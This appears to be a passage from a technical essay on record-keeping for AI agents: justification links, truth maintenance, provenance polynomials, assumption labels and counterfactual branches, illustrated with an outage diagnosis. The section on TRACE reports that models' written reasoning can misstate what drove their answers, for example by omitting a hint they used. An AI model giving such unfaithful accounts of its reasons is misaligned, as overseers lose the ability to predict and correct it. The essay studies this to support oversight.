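Stacey and colleagues therefore tried a combined score that relies more on the token probability as a case gets further from the probe's training data. On short answers it scored at least 0.57 in every setting, but on long answers from unfamiliar datasets both the combined score and its two components were close to chance. The method is more promising for an agent that fills in short fields.

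A developer can't use a probe on a model they can reach only through a text interface, and may have to retrain the probe after retraining the model. Since the model doesn't write the probe's score, another program has to add it to the record. The score should go in a separate field from the model's stated confidence so that an overseer can see when the two differ.

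## Recording why an entry was made or changed

Suppose the agent's record lists the cause of the outage as "unknown". A log then shows failed database writes on host A, and the agent overwrites three fields:

```
before:   cause: unknown     host: unknown   action: none
after:    cause: database    host: A         action: restart database
```

The next day, a technician finds that the log came from a test machine. The record contains the agent's conclusions but doesn't link them to the log. An overseer can't tell whether the host entry depended on the same log, or whether another test also pointed to the database, so the only safe course is to investigate everything again. A confidence of 0.9 beside the cause would not help, because it isn't linked to the evidence that raised it. Badhe and colleagues' agent has this weakness by design, since it discards its reasoning after every step. A full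 transcript would keep the reasoning, but someone would have to reread it. A justification is a recorded link from an entry to the premises it depends on, and it lets a program find the affected entries.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

The classic design is Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979. It keeps a node for each belief and labels it IN if the belief currently has support and OUT if it doesn't. OUT does not mean false, so a claim and its negation can both be OUT.

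Each justification has two lists, one of nodes that must be IN and one of nodes that must be OUT. The justification is valid when both lists are satisfied, and a node is IN when at least one of its justifications is valid. An observation has a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid. A node with no justification at all is OUT. For the outage, the agent might store these nodes:

| Node | Must be IN | Must be OUT | Label at first | Label after the log proves false |
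|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1: incident 4172 is open | (nothing) | (nothing) | IN | IN |
| n2: the log shows failed writes on A | (nothing) | (nothing) | IN | IN |
| n3: the log is false | no justification at first | | OUT | IN |
| n4: database fault on A | n2 | n3 | IN | OUT |
| n5: network fault on B | no justification | | OUT | OUT |
| n6: cause unknown | n1 | n4, n5 | OUT | IN |
| n7: restart the database on A | n4 | (nothing) | IN | OUT |
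| n8: disk alarm on A | (nothing) | (nothing) | IN | IN |
| n9: move users off A | n4, or else n8 | (nothing) | IN | IN |

When the technician reports the error, the program gives n3 a justification, and n3 becomes IN. The only justification for n4 required n3 to be OUT, so n4 loses its support. The program then checks the nodes that mention n4. The restart order, n7, has no other support and becomes OUT. Moving users off host A has a second justification, the disk alarm, so it stays IN. "Cause unknown" becomes IN again, because neither explanation now has support. The program reads the labels of n5 and n8 along the way but doesn't have to recompute them. In JSON, the entry for the database fault could look like this:

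```json
{
  "id": "n4",
  "claim": "database fault on host A",
  "justifications": [{"in": ["n2"], "out": ["n3"]}]
}
```

Circular support needs extra care. Suppose the agent explains a slow website by the database fault and also lists the slow website as a further justification for the fault. Once the log proves false, each of these two nodes would still have a valid justification from the other. Doyle's procedure therefore clears the labels of all the nodes that might be affected and rebuilds them from nodes outside the group. Neither the slow website nor the database fault gets any outside support, so both become OUT. (If someone had observed the slow website directly, it would stay IN and would support the fault.)

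When the system finds a contradiction, such as both explanations being IN although only one fault occurred, it traces their justifications back to the underlying assumptions, withdraws one of those assumptions and records that they cannot all hold together. A later design by Johan de Kleer labels each node with the smallest sets of assumptions that would support it, so a program can consult several contexts at once.

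### Sources that work together and sources that replace each other

Database theorists record alternative support as algebra. Todd Green describes their method, provenance polynomials, in a survey chapter that draws on his work with Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen. A multiplication sign joins sources that a derivation uses together, and a plus sign separates derivations that would each be enough. Suppose the database fault on A follows from the write log (e1) together with a list showing which machine produced the log (e2), or from a technician's direct test (e3). The program attaches e1·e2 + e3 to the entry. If a source proves false, the program replaces it with zero:

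| Source lost | What remains | Database fault on A |
|---|---|---|
| e3 | e1·e2 | stays |
| e1 | e3 | stays |
| e1 and e3 | 0 | goes |

A flat list of sources can't support this calculation. Green gives an example in which two rows of a query result both have the source list {r, s}, but one row can be derived from r alone and the other from s alone. If r is unreliable, a program with only the lists has to treat the two rows alike. The rows' polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. Replacing r with zero reduces the first to zero, which removes that row, and reduces the second to 2s², so the second row stays in the result.

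The same expression can be used to answer other questions. In a lecture example, Suciu (2026) gives each source in the polynomial p·r + q·t a score. Multiplying the scores within each derivation and taking the larger product gives max(0.9 × 0.8, 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.72. The conditions in a conditional table obey the same algebra if they contain no "not", with switches in place of sources. In slides titled *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) list trust conditions and the effects of deletions as their interest in provenance. But provenance polynomials have no counterpart to Doyle's OUT list, so they can't express "unless the log is false" as a reason.

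Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, build this kind of support into a ledger for agents that run experiments and write papers. The ledger links evidence to claims, and claims to decisions and to statements in the manuscript. Each claim has one or more sufficient sets of evidence, and may also have required premises and other dependencies:

```
a claim stands if   every item in at least one sufficient set stands
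              and   every required premise stands
              and   every other dependency stands
```

A claim with the sufficient sets {E1, E2} and {E3} is kept if E1 is lost, because E3 is enough, but it is removed if both E1 and E3 are lost. It is also removed if a required premise is lost, even if all three items stand. The "other dependencies" are things the claim relies on that don't count as evidence for it, such as a step that prepares the data.

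A simpler ledger would store a separate link from each item to the claim and keep the claim while any link remained. Such links can't express "E1 and E2 are both needed". On artificial research histories, a ledger with single links detected only 20.5% of the claims that should have been withdrawn, while the full ledger detected all of them. Withdrawing everything downstream of a lost item removed 30.3% of the claims that another route still supported. These histories were built to contain cases that single links can't express, so the percentages show how each simpler method fails but not how often it would fail in real research.

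### Whether a record needs reasons at all

Doyle's system follows the foundations approach, in which a belief should be kept only while the reasons for it hold. In coherence theories, a person who learns something new should restore consistency while giving up as little as possible, and needs no record of where each belief came from. The best-known formal theory of this kind is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) explains its three operations. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it.

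Almeida and Casals adapt an example in which John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. It seems to follow that Massaguassú is in Portugal. A person who believes all this then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. The beliefs now conflict, but logic alone doesn't determine which one to drop. In AGM, the choice depends on a ranking of how firmly the person holds each belief, but there is little guidance on how to obtain the ranking.

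The strongest argument for coherence is that people mostly don't remember why they believe things. Gilbert Harman pointed out in 1986 that someone who kept only the beliefs they could still justify would have to abandon much of what they know. Similarly, a language model may have learned that writes to a full disk fail, but it can't link this to a document. If every premise needed a source, the record would never be complete, so even a foundations record has to include some entries without one.

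The argument for foundations is that an agent can otherwise keep a conclusion after giving up its only reason for it. Suppose the agent believes that the log is genuine, that a genuine log would mean a database fault, and that there is a database fault. If it then withdraws the belief that the log is genuine, the other two beliefs are still consistent, and AGM's rules allow the agent to keep both, along with any order to restart the database. A suitable ranking would remove the belief in the fault too, but someone would have to build that belief's dependence on the log into the ranking.

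Both approaches have practical problems. Almeida and Casals report that AGM's operations are intractable in the worst case, while the earlier computational systems were practical but had no systematic standard of rational change. A compromise, called a belief base, stores only the basic beliefs and derives the rest again when needed, so that a conclusion disappears with its premises. If a language model did the deriving, it would have to run again after each change and might produce a different result. An agent may not need stored reasons to decide what to do next, but an overseer who asks what the false log affected does need them, at least for entries that led to an action.

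### How well models withdraw what has lost its support

Recorded links help only if someone or something acts on them. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests whether language models do so themselves. Each scenario lists premises, prepared actions, the premises each action depends on and any alternatives. Events then arrive, such as a correction to some evidence or the end of a permission. If premise p proves false, the model should withdraw an action that needs p but continue with one that can rely on either p or q. At every step, it assigns each action one of eight options, including "proceed", "verify", "withdraw" and "resume".

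Three open models went through 350 scenarios under three different prompts, which gave 3,150 episodes. Withdrawal recall, the share of newly blocked actions that a model withdrew, was never above 0.06. The table gives the numbers for one of the prompts, with the recall of a version of the smallest model that Abouzahra fine-tuned on the task:

| Dependency structures | Newly blocked actions | Qwen2.5-3B withdrew | Qwen2.5-7B withdrew | Llama-3.1-8B withdrew | Recall of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B |
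|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in fine-tuning | 372 | 17 | 15 | 0 | 0.71 |
| New families | 188 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 0.86 |
| New combinations | 194 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

Only one of the 3,150 episodes matched the reference completely, but a match required every option and every report of an illegitimate event to be right. The low recall is better evidence of a specific failure. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly kept proposing blocked actions, while Qwen2.5-7B often chose "verify" or "decline" where the policy called for withdrawing or proceeding. In 34 cases where an action still had an alternative, none of the three models withdrew it, but models that almost never withdraw anything would pass that test anyway.

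The task can be learned through fine-tuning, but fine-tuning had side effects. A version trained without cases of surviving alternatives wrongly withdrew 26 of the same 34 actions. Both fine-tuned versions also stopped reporting forged permissions. The results are weak evidence about stronger models, since the three models tested have at most 8 billion parameters and date from 2024. Abouzahra also notes that the output format and the limit of 384 tokens per reply may have caused some of the errors.

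He, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded Continuation* that a larger model, GPT-4o, could follow supplied links almost perfectly. They asked it which reasoning steps would lose support if a given premise no longer held. Its answers were exactly right in all 64 scenarios when it was given only the relevant chain (about 550 tokens), and in 61 when it was given the full case file (51,000 tokens). In each of the other three, it included one extra step. This task is simpler than Abouzahra's because the model doesn't have to choose among eight options or distinguish valid repairs from invalid ones.

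He and colleagues' own system uses a program to track what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. A language model called the Interpreter translates each turn of a conversation into operations such as "observe", "hypothesize" and "revise", and the program applies them to a stored map of the claims. To find the effects of a withdrawn premise, the program collects the claims that depend directly on it, then the claims that depend on those, until it finds no more. With the true dependencies supplied, this search found exactly the affected claims in all 64 scenarios, while a search for direct dependents alone did so in 13. He and colleagues prove that the full search finds every recorded dependent, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

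The map helped models answer questions about long conversations when a relevant premise had been revised. Models using it scored 0.249 on these questions, compared with 0.202 for a system that retrieved passages from the conversation. When no premise had been revised, models using the map scored 0.347 and the retrieval system scored 0.353.

However, the program accepts a claim only if everything in its recorded chain of support still stands. It would treat e1·e2 + e3 as needing all three sources, and would flag the database fault on A after losing any one of them. That is reasonable for a warning a person will review. A program that automatically cancelled actions would need the sufficient sets of the AutoResearch ledger to avoid stopping work that still had good support.

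### Who supplies the links

All these programs depend on the links being right. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues damaged the links in their artificial histories and counted how many invalid manuscript statements the ledger still accepted:

| Damage to the recorded links | Invalid statements accepted |
|---|---|
| 5% of links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of links missing | 24.2% |
| Every "both needed" recorded as separate supports | 57.1% |
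| 10% false links | 23.4% |
| 30% false links | 61.2% |

A few missing links do a lot of damage because one omission can leave a claim, and everything built on it, unprotected. A false link can be just as harmful because it looks like an alternative source and keeps an unsupported claim in place. The ledger cannot detect either mistake, and it reports no violation if nobody registers a dependency.

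Ordinary software can capture some links automatically. A database engine tracks which rows it combines to produce an answer, so it can build the polynomial as it runs the query. For an agent, a program can log which files the model opened before it changed an entry. But the model may have opened ten files and needed only one, and the log doesn't show whether two files were needed together or either was enough, so somebody has to add that information. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues tried the ledger on 13 real corrections to scientific software. It withdrew and restored the affected claims correctly every time, but the developers had written the links themselves. The researchers have not measured how well real agents register dependencies.

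A language model can also supply the links, and He and colleagues report good results on a test that presents explicit edits to a set of statements. The Interpreter recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that withdrew a relevant premise. Natural conversation was harder. In a 13-turn discussion among three engineers, Claude Sonnet 4 chose exactly the right set of operations for 63% of turns and GPT-4o for 52%, even with a summary of the current map in the prompt. These figures measure only the type of operation, so a "revise" counted as correct can still point to the wrong premise.

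When the agent writes its own links, a link may also fail to give the reason the agent acted on. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) collects earlier evidence for this concern. In some experiments, models gave the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupted the written reasoning. In others, reasoning models used a hint to reach an answer but mentioned the hint less than half the time. Similarly, an agent could settle on "database" because the last five outages were database faults, and then cite the log because it was the best evidence available.

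Such a link can correctly justify an entry but misstate why the model wrote it. The log does support a database fault, so the program is right to withdraw the entry if the log proves false. The model's actual reason may not matter for deciding what the record should contain, but it matters a great deal to an overseer who wants to predict the agent's next step. If the actual reason was past outages, the agent is likely to write "database" again as soon as the program clears the field, citing a different log. Only tests of whether entries drive behaviour can distinguish links that give the actual reason from links that don't.

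### Three things a "reason" field may hold

Many records would have a single text field for the reason, where an agent might write "write log confirms database fault". This names a source but doesn't explain how failed writes lead to a database fault or why the log deserves trust. Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which Chang and Chang use in their schema, helps to separate these parts. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda (the grounds), so he is presumably a British subject. The warrant is the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and the backing for that rule is the nationality statutes.

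An agent's record needs a similar division, with one change. Toulmin's backing supports the rule, while an overseer also needs to know why the agent accepted the source. For the outage, the parts could be:

| Part of the reason | Outage example | What to do if it is wrong | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Lines 210–260 of the write log | Withdraw the entries that have no other support | The file exists and hasn't changed |
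| Inference rule | Failed writes on a host whose network responds mean a database fault | Re-examine every entry that used the rule, even where the logs are sound | The rule is on an approved list and, if it is formal, its conditions hold |
| Judgement that the source suffices | The log comes from host A itself, and its clock agrees with the other hosts' clocks | Re-examine every entry that accepted a log on these grounds, although the log may be correct | Someone filled in the field |

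Storing all three in separate fields, with an identifier for each rule, lets a program find the other entries made with the same faulty rule, which it can't do if they are all in one string.

TRACE has fields for a verdict, premises, warrants, evidence, source credibility, objections and revision history. Chang and Chang pair the schema with a rule that an agent may not make a lasting change, such as saving a memory or approving a plan, without a record. Nobody may edit a stored record, so a correction becomes a new revision linked to the old one. A program that receives an incomplete record must withhold the action. In the outage, the false log would lead to a new revision, and the old one would still show "database" as the earlier conclusion, with the agent's reason for it.

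The schema also labels each part of an argument by origin. A warrant can be "stated" by the source, "elicited" by a question, "reconstructed" by the evaluator or "absent". This would let an overseer see that a warrant is a later guess at an agent's reasoning and not something the agent wrote when it made the entry. But the label is only as reliable as the process that assigns it, and TRACE accepts any valid record, however it was produced. Chang and Chang make no claim about performance and leave testing a working system to later work. A compulsory warrant field, like a compulsory confidence field, may also fill up with plausible but baseless entries.

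The AutoResearch ledger does not record any judgement of whether an experiment is a valid test of the claim. Its programs can confirm that a file is unchanged, that a run succeeded and that a recorded result can be reproduced from the file. "Verified" in this ledger therefore never means that anyone has judged the evidence to be good enough. An overseer has to look elsewhere for that judgement, whereas a TRACE record may contain one that no program has been able to check.

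## Keeping suppositions and counterfactuals apart from facts

A justification records why an agent believes an entry, but an agent also has to reason from claims it doesn't believe. Suppose the outage record gives "database" as the cause, and the agent wants to know whether a network fault would explain why the alert came late. A record with one current state leaves it two options:

```
write the supposition:    cause: network      (the record now reports a network fault)
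leave it out:             cause: database     (the record has no trace of the question)
```

If the agent writes "network" as a supposition, another program may read the entry as a finding and send an engineer to replace a switch. If the agent leaves the entry alone, its conclusions about the network exist only in the model's text. A confidence field doesn't help, because a supposition isn't a claim about what is likely, and the agent can suppose something it knows to be false.

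Doyle's truth maintenance system has the same limit, since its IN and OUT labels describe one set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer called this the "single-state problem" in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). It makes comparing two equally plausible explanations very hard. If two claims conflict, the system works on one and drops the other, although the conflict rules out only the conclusions that need both. To switch assumptions temporarily, the agent has to introduce a contradiction, which it can't remove afterwards.

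### Labels that list assumptions

De Kleer's own system stores each claim with the assumptions under which it holds. He had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works, predicts the measurements and compares them with the real ones. A mismatch means that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, so the program has to record which assumptions each prediction depends on. It also has to keep predictions that contradict each other.

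A set of assumptions is called an environment, and a claim holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. A claim's label is a list of environments. For the outage, suppose the agent has two rules. The database's log puts the first failed write fifteen minutes before the alert, so a database fault means that the alert was late, provided that the clocks are correct. A network fault would have delayed the alert whatever the clocks said. In JSON, the entry could look like this:

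```json
{
  "claim": "the alert was late",
  "holds_under": [
    ["database fault", "clocks correct"],
    ["network fault"]
  ]
}
```

Neither fault is asserted as a fact. To test whether the alert was late under a given set of assumptions, a program checks whether that set contains one of the listed environments. The set {network fault, clocks correct} contains one, so the claim holds under those assumptions. The set {database fault} contains none, because it lacks the assumption that the clocks are correct.

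Now suppose the agent adds a rule that a late alert and a database fault together mean that users lost data before anyone knew. The program combines each environment for "the alert was late" with the assumption of a database fault. The agent has also recorded that the two faults are incompatible, which makes {database fault, network fault} a contradictory set, or nogood. The program discards any environment that contains a nogood:

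```
{database fault, clocks correct} + {database fault} = {database fault, clocks correct}   keep
{network fault}                  + {database fault} = {network fault, database fault}    nogood
```

The new claim about lost data therefore has one environment, {database fault, clocks correct}. If a technician finds that the clocks were wrong, {clocks correct} becomes a nogood by itself. The claim then has no environment left, while "the alert was late" still holds under {network fault}.

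De Kleer requires four things of a label. Every environment must be free of contradictions, and the claim must follow from each one. The label must cover every consistent set of assumptions that supports the claim, and no environment in it may contain another. In his worked example, combining two labels gives four environments. The program drops one because it adds an unnecessary assumption to a smaller environment, and another because it contains a nogood.

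An observed fact needs no assumptions, so its label contains the empty environment. In JSON that is `[[]]`, while `[]` means that no known set of assumptions supports the claim. A developer who confuses the two will treat unsupported claims as facts. If a test later confirms the network fault, the fault's label becomes `[[]]`, and so does the label of "the alert was late". The program moves both claims from supposition to fact without the agent rewriting anything.

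However, the basic system can't reason by cases. If the clocks are certainly correct and the logs prove that one of the two faults occurred, the alert was late either way, but the label still lists the two faults as separate assumptions. De Kleer's justifications can express only "these claims together imply that one", and he handles "or" in a companion paper.

The AutoResearch ledger has part of this design. Its sufficient sets of evidence work like the environments in a label, as Kumar and colleagues point out, but it has no way to switch between contexts. Contradictory evidence only makes a claim "contested". An agent therefore couldn't use the ledger to keep two incompatible explanations and the conclusions drawn from each.

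### How large the labels can get

With n assumptions there are 2^n possible environments. The three assumptions in the outage example give eight, and the nogood removes two of them. Twenty assumptions give 1,048,576. A label never includes them all, because no environment in it may contain another, but with twenty assumptions it can still have up to 184,756 entries.

De Kleer nevertheless calls the method practical with a thousand assumptions. The program stores only the smallest environments, and a small nogood rules out every larger set that contains it. He thinks it is hard to construct a problem that forces the program through all 2^n environments, unless setting it up takes exponential work or the problem has that many solutions.

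An agent could run into the second exception by accident. If it has thirty open incidents with two explanations each and adds the claim "every incident has an explanation", that claim's label needs a separate entry for each of more than a billion combinations of explanations. In practice, labels also tended to grow combinatorially as users of the method tackled more complex problems. A developer can limit this growth by computing labels only for claims about a single incident, or by capping the number of suppositions open at once.

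### What a counterfactual holds fixed

A label can keep the consequences of "no database fault" apart from the facts, but it doesn't determine what else is true in that branch. Philosophers illustrate the difficulty with two sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald seems to have acted alone.

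David Lewis credited this pair to a 1970 paper by Ernest Adams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams's actual examples were about whether Kennedy "is alive today" or "would be alive today", and he discussed which was justified without calling either true.

The outage gives a similar pair of conditionals. The logs narrowed the cause to a database fault on A or a network fault on B. Suppose a test has since confirmed the database fault. "If the database didn't fail, the network did" still follows from the logs, but "If the database hadn't failed, the network would have" doesn't, because nothing was wrong with the network. Both conditionals assume there was no database fault, so a branch called "no database fault" could contain either a network fault, as in the first, or no outage at all, as in the second.

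Grammar doesn't reliably show which question someone is asking. In an example by Dorothy Edgington, the FBI narrows the suspects to Oswald and Jones, then arrests Oswald. Its director explains why the agents also brought in Jones: "If Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones." The sentence has the form of a counterfactual, but it can be true as a report of what the evidence allowed.

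Nelson Goodman showed in 1947 that a counterfactual can't just change one fact and keep all the others. If someone had struck a certain dry match, it would have lit, so we can't keep the fact that it did not light. Similarly, the agent can't remove the database fault and keep every other field, because one of those fields records the outage. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that would still be true if the match had been struck, but noticed that this defines one counterfactual in terms of others.

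When people consider a counterfactual, the context often decides which facts they hold fixed. In W. V. Quine's example, if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he would have used either the atom bomb or catapults, depending on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or his weapons. A program reading a record has no conversation to rely on, so the record has to state which facts are held fixed.

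### An intervention on the outage

Causal models make that choice explicit. A structural equation model lists variables and gives an equation for each one that depends on others. For the outage it might be:

```
disk_full       =   yes                    (set outside the model)
switch_failed   =   no                     (set outside the model)
backup_failed   :=  disk_full
database_fault  :=  disk_full
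network_fault   :=  switch_failed
outage          :=  database_fault or network_fault
```

To find out what would have happened without the database fault, a program deletes the equation for database_fault, sets the variable to "no" and recalculates whatever depends on it. The outage disappears, but the disk stays full because it does not depend on the fault, and the backup still fails. Balke and Pearl developed this reading of counterfactuals in the 1990s. Their *Counterfactual Probabilities* treats the "if" part as made true by an outside action, and lists fault diagnosis as one of the uses.

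People sometimes reason backwards as well. In Frank Jackson's example, a friend who isn't suicidal sits on the edge of a roof. If the friend were to jump, they would die, but one can also say that the friend would have jumped only with a net in place. An agent that reasons in the second way would conclude that without a database fault the disk must have had space, so the backup would have worked. The same starting point, "no database fault", gives three different branches:

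| Variable | What happened | Diagnosis was wrong, but the outage is certain | Intervention on the fault | Reasoning back to its cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk full | yes | no | yes | no |
| Backup failed | yes | no | yes | no |
| Database fault | yes | no | no | no |
| Network fault | no | yes | no | no |
| Outage | yes | yes | no | no |

A record of a counterfactual must therefore include at least the starting state, the variable it changes, the version of the causal model and the equations it removes. An overseer can then rerun the calculation, but a program can't confirm that the equations describe the computer room correctly. That requires experiments and people who know the machines.

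When a counterfactual depends on a hidden condition, the agent must also infer that condition from what it has observed. Suppose a database crash leaves a lock file behind 30% of the time, and a restart fails exactly when there is a lock file. A restart after a new crash has a 70% chance of working. But if the agent has tried a restart and seen it fail, an earlier restart after that same crash would have failed too, because the lock file had been there since the crash.

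The calculation has three steps, which *Counterfactual Reasoning with Disjunctive Knowledge in a Linear Structural Equation Model* (2017) credits to Balke and Pearl. Abduction infers the hidden conditions, here the presence of a lock file, from what happened. Action makes the change, here an earlier restart. Prediction works out the result of that change under the same hidden conditions. A branch that starts from the visible fields alone would leave out the lock file and give 70%.

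An agent often knows only how frequently one thing follows another. Suppose that of 100 similar hosts, 70 would have a database fault if their disks were full, and 20 would have one if they had free space. Between 0 and 20 of the 70 would have failed even with free space. So if a host with a full disk failed, the probability that free space would have prevented the fault is between 50/70, or 71%, and 100%. *Counterfactual Probabilities* makes the general point that such frequencies give only bounds, whereas probabilities for the mechanisms give an exact answer. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) likewise reports that the three-step procedure is correct for causal models, but that Pearl was wrong to extend it to networks that store only probabilities. In these cases the record should hold an interval, because a single number would make the frequencies look more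 informative than they are.

### Simpler ways to keep branches

Most developers won't build an assumption-based system for an agent that tries out a few ideas. They can choose among several simpler arrangements, each with its own typical leak:

| Arrangement | What an overseer can check | How a supposition reaches the main record |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption labels | Which assumptions each entry needs | The agent omits a link, so the label is too short |
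| Branch column | Which branch each entry belongs to | A query forgets the filter, or the default branch is "main" |
| Copied record | Every field that differs from the original | Someone copies a result back without its assumption |
| Search tree | Which choices the agent tried | A program takes the latest node for the current state |
| Version-control branch | Every file that differs from the original | A merge brings in the supposition along with the fix |

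A branch column is the simplest option. Each entry gets a value such as "main" or "suppose network fault", and a program selects "main" to retrieve facts. But the agent has to set the value correctly every time, including on conclusions it draws ten steps later. With labels, the agent marks only the original supposition, and the program computes the other labels from the justification links. The links also make a branch column safer, because a program can reject any entry in "main" that cites an entry from another branch as a premise.

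Some results derived in a branch can be added to the main record. If "the alert was late" follows from supposing a network fault, the main record can include the conditional "if there was a network fault, the alert was late", but not "the alert was late" on its own. If the supposition leads to a contradiction with known facts, the main record can include "there was no network fault".

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *5W1H+Which*, propose similar rules for an index of business documents. They keep a what-if scenario in an isolated branch and don't let its outputs enter the store of facts automatically. Each claim also has a status, such as observation, plan, inference or hypothesis, and a separate field for whether anyone has validated it. In their example, a company plans to move a service to the cloud next year. An index that changes the service's location because of this plan records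 an intention as a fact. Liu and colleagues have not yet run experiments to test the proposal.

Copying the whole record gives stronger isolation, because the agent can change anything in the copy. But corrections to the original don't reach the copies, and de Kleer objects that what an agent learns in one snapshot is hard to transfer to another. Copying can also be slow. The AutoResearch ledger applies each revision to a private copy, then commits it or rolls it back. Kumar and colleagues report that a revision took about 65 seconds with 100,000 stored statements, and that finding the affected entries took less than 1% of that time. Each revision also rewrote a 72-megabyte snapshot.

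Search trees repeat work for a related reason. The search discards results when it backs up, and it reaches the same contradiction again under different earlier choices that had nothing to do with it. De Kleer describes a puzzle with three yes-or-no choices, each requiring a lengthy calculation. Trying every combination from scratch takes 24 calculations. Backing up to the last choice instead takes 14, eight of which are still easy to avoid.

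*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) builds branches into the operating system. Several agents start from the same frozen set of files, and each writes its changes to a separate layer. The first branch to commit passes its changes to the parent, while an abort discards them. This suits a search for a working repair, but for a diagnosis it brings back the single-state problem, since only one branch is kept. A commit also doesn't separate repairs from guesses. If an agent wrote "cause: network" in a state file to try out an idea and then found a useful fix, committing the branch would pass both to the parent.

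An isolated branch can still leak if it covers only part of what the agent is using. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) considers an agent whose Python program has an open connection to a database. If the developer branches only the program, its speculative updates reach the shared database, where other branches can see them. If the developer branches only the database, the program keeps out-of-date information in memory. The paper concludes that a correct branch must capture a consistent slice of both. For a language model, that slice arguably includes the transcript. If an agent supposes a network fault in a branch and later deletes the branch's files but keeps the text, it will still read that supposition before writing its next entry.

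### Evidence from language agents

The closest measurements concern failed attempts that stay in the transcript. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small agents repeat a call that has just failed, describes earlier work by Yang. In the model that Yang fitted to results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the error rate of a retry was 7.1 times as high when the context still contained the failed attempt as when it did not. Treating three tries as independent overestimated the chance of at least one success by 17.4 percentage points.

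The same paper cites a 2022 finding that a model is more likely to repeat a sentence the more often it appears in the context. This is a concern for suppositions, which an agent may restate at every step of a branch. Because a supposition, unlike a failed attempt, may describe something that never happened, these results only suggest that starting each branch in a fresh context would help.

Other work measures related abilities. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) has a rubric that counts how often a model's reasoning introduces a new rival explanation. It excludes plans of the form "if I do X, then Y" and alternatives that the model mentions and immediately rejects. A high count would show that the agent considered a network fault, but not that it kept it out of the record. Liu and colleagues cite WhatIfBench, which tests whether models preserve a counterfactual premise and reason consistently from it.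 A model could do both perfectly and still save its conclusion as a fact.

Marking an entry doesn't guarantee that the agent respects the mark. Liu and colleagues also describe a study in which memory records that had been declared invalid could still influence what an agent retrieved and did. They caution that one of the study's experiments used an override to make expired records retrievable, though the memory system withholds them by default.

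The bookkeeping is reliable if the links are given. On artificial research histories, a program in de Kleer's style agreed with the reference answer in all 3,600 revisions that Kumar and colleagues tested. These studies do not measure how often a language model writes a supposed claim into its main record. A developer could test this by asking an agent to work out the consequences of a false supposition partway through a task, then counting the main entries that rely on it. Running the same tasks without the supposition would show how many of those errors the agent makes anyway.

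## Recording things the schema did not foresee

A designer who adds branches or assumption labels still decides which fields each branch contains. Suppose the outage began when a cleaner unplugged host A, but the schema accepts only "database" or "network" as the cause. The agent has to enter a wrong value or, if the schema allows it, leave the field empty. An overseer then has to know what an empty field means.

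### When a missing entry counts as a denial

If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, most people would conclude that the flight doesn't go there. This conclusion relies on the rule that anything that doesn't follow from the database is false, which Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, calls the closed-world assumption. On the open-world reading, a missing entry means only that the database doesn't determine whether the flight goes there.

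The closed-world assumption saves a lot of storage. In one of Reiter's examples, four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairs, and the database lists only the four that are true. Under the closed-world assumption, a query for teachers who do not teach student B returns the two who have no entry with B. Under an open-world assumption it returns nobody, because either of them might teach B without the database listing it. To return those two teachers, an open-world database would also have to store the eight negative facts. But Reiter warns that leaving them out presumes total knowledge of the subject. If nobody knows whether a teacher has a certain student, a closed-world database that omits the pair treats it as false.

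The closed-world assumption can also contradict the database. Suppose the database contains only the statement "database fault on A or network fault on B". Neither fault follows from this statement, so the assumption adds that neither occurred, which contradicts the statement. Reiter shows that this can't happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are facts and rules with at most one positive conclusion. Flat records are safe because they list only definite facts, which are Horn clauses.

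A developer can choose different readings for different parts of the record. If the help desk logs every incident, the list of incidents can be closed while each incident's list of causes stays open. A program can check a yes-or-no field such as "causes_complete" to determine which reading applies.

### Four meanings of an empty field

Suppose the outage record has a field for the switch that failed, and the agent leaves it empty:

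| Meaning | Situation | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | A switch failed, but the logs don't show which | Find out which one |
| Known not to exist | The agent tested every switch, and all of them work | Look for another cause |
| Not applicable | The host has no network connection | Skip the field |
| Not yet considered | The agent hasn't looked at the switches | Start looking |

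A program that makes the closed-world assumption would conclude in all four cases that no switch failed. That is false in the first case and unfounded in the last.

JSON has only two ways to leave a field empty, an explicit null and a missing key, and developers disagree about whether they differ. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from business documents, scores a missing key the same as a null. A different benchmark also named *ExtractBench* (2026), for complex structured extraction, distinguishes the two. It counts an omission when the model leaves out the key for a value that is in the document, and a hallucination when the model fills in a field that should be null.

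Outside a benchmark, no answer key shows which kind of gap a program has found. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on the cold-spray process, reports that a missing field could mean that the article never discussed the topic or that the model overlooked it. The model also added fields nobody had asked for. Some of these held requested values under the wrong name, so the researchers matched them to missing fields with similar names.

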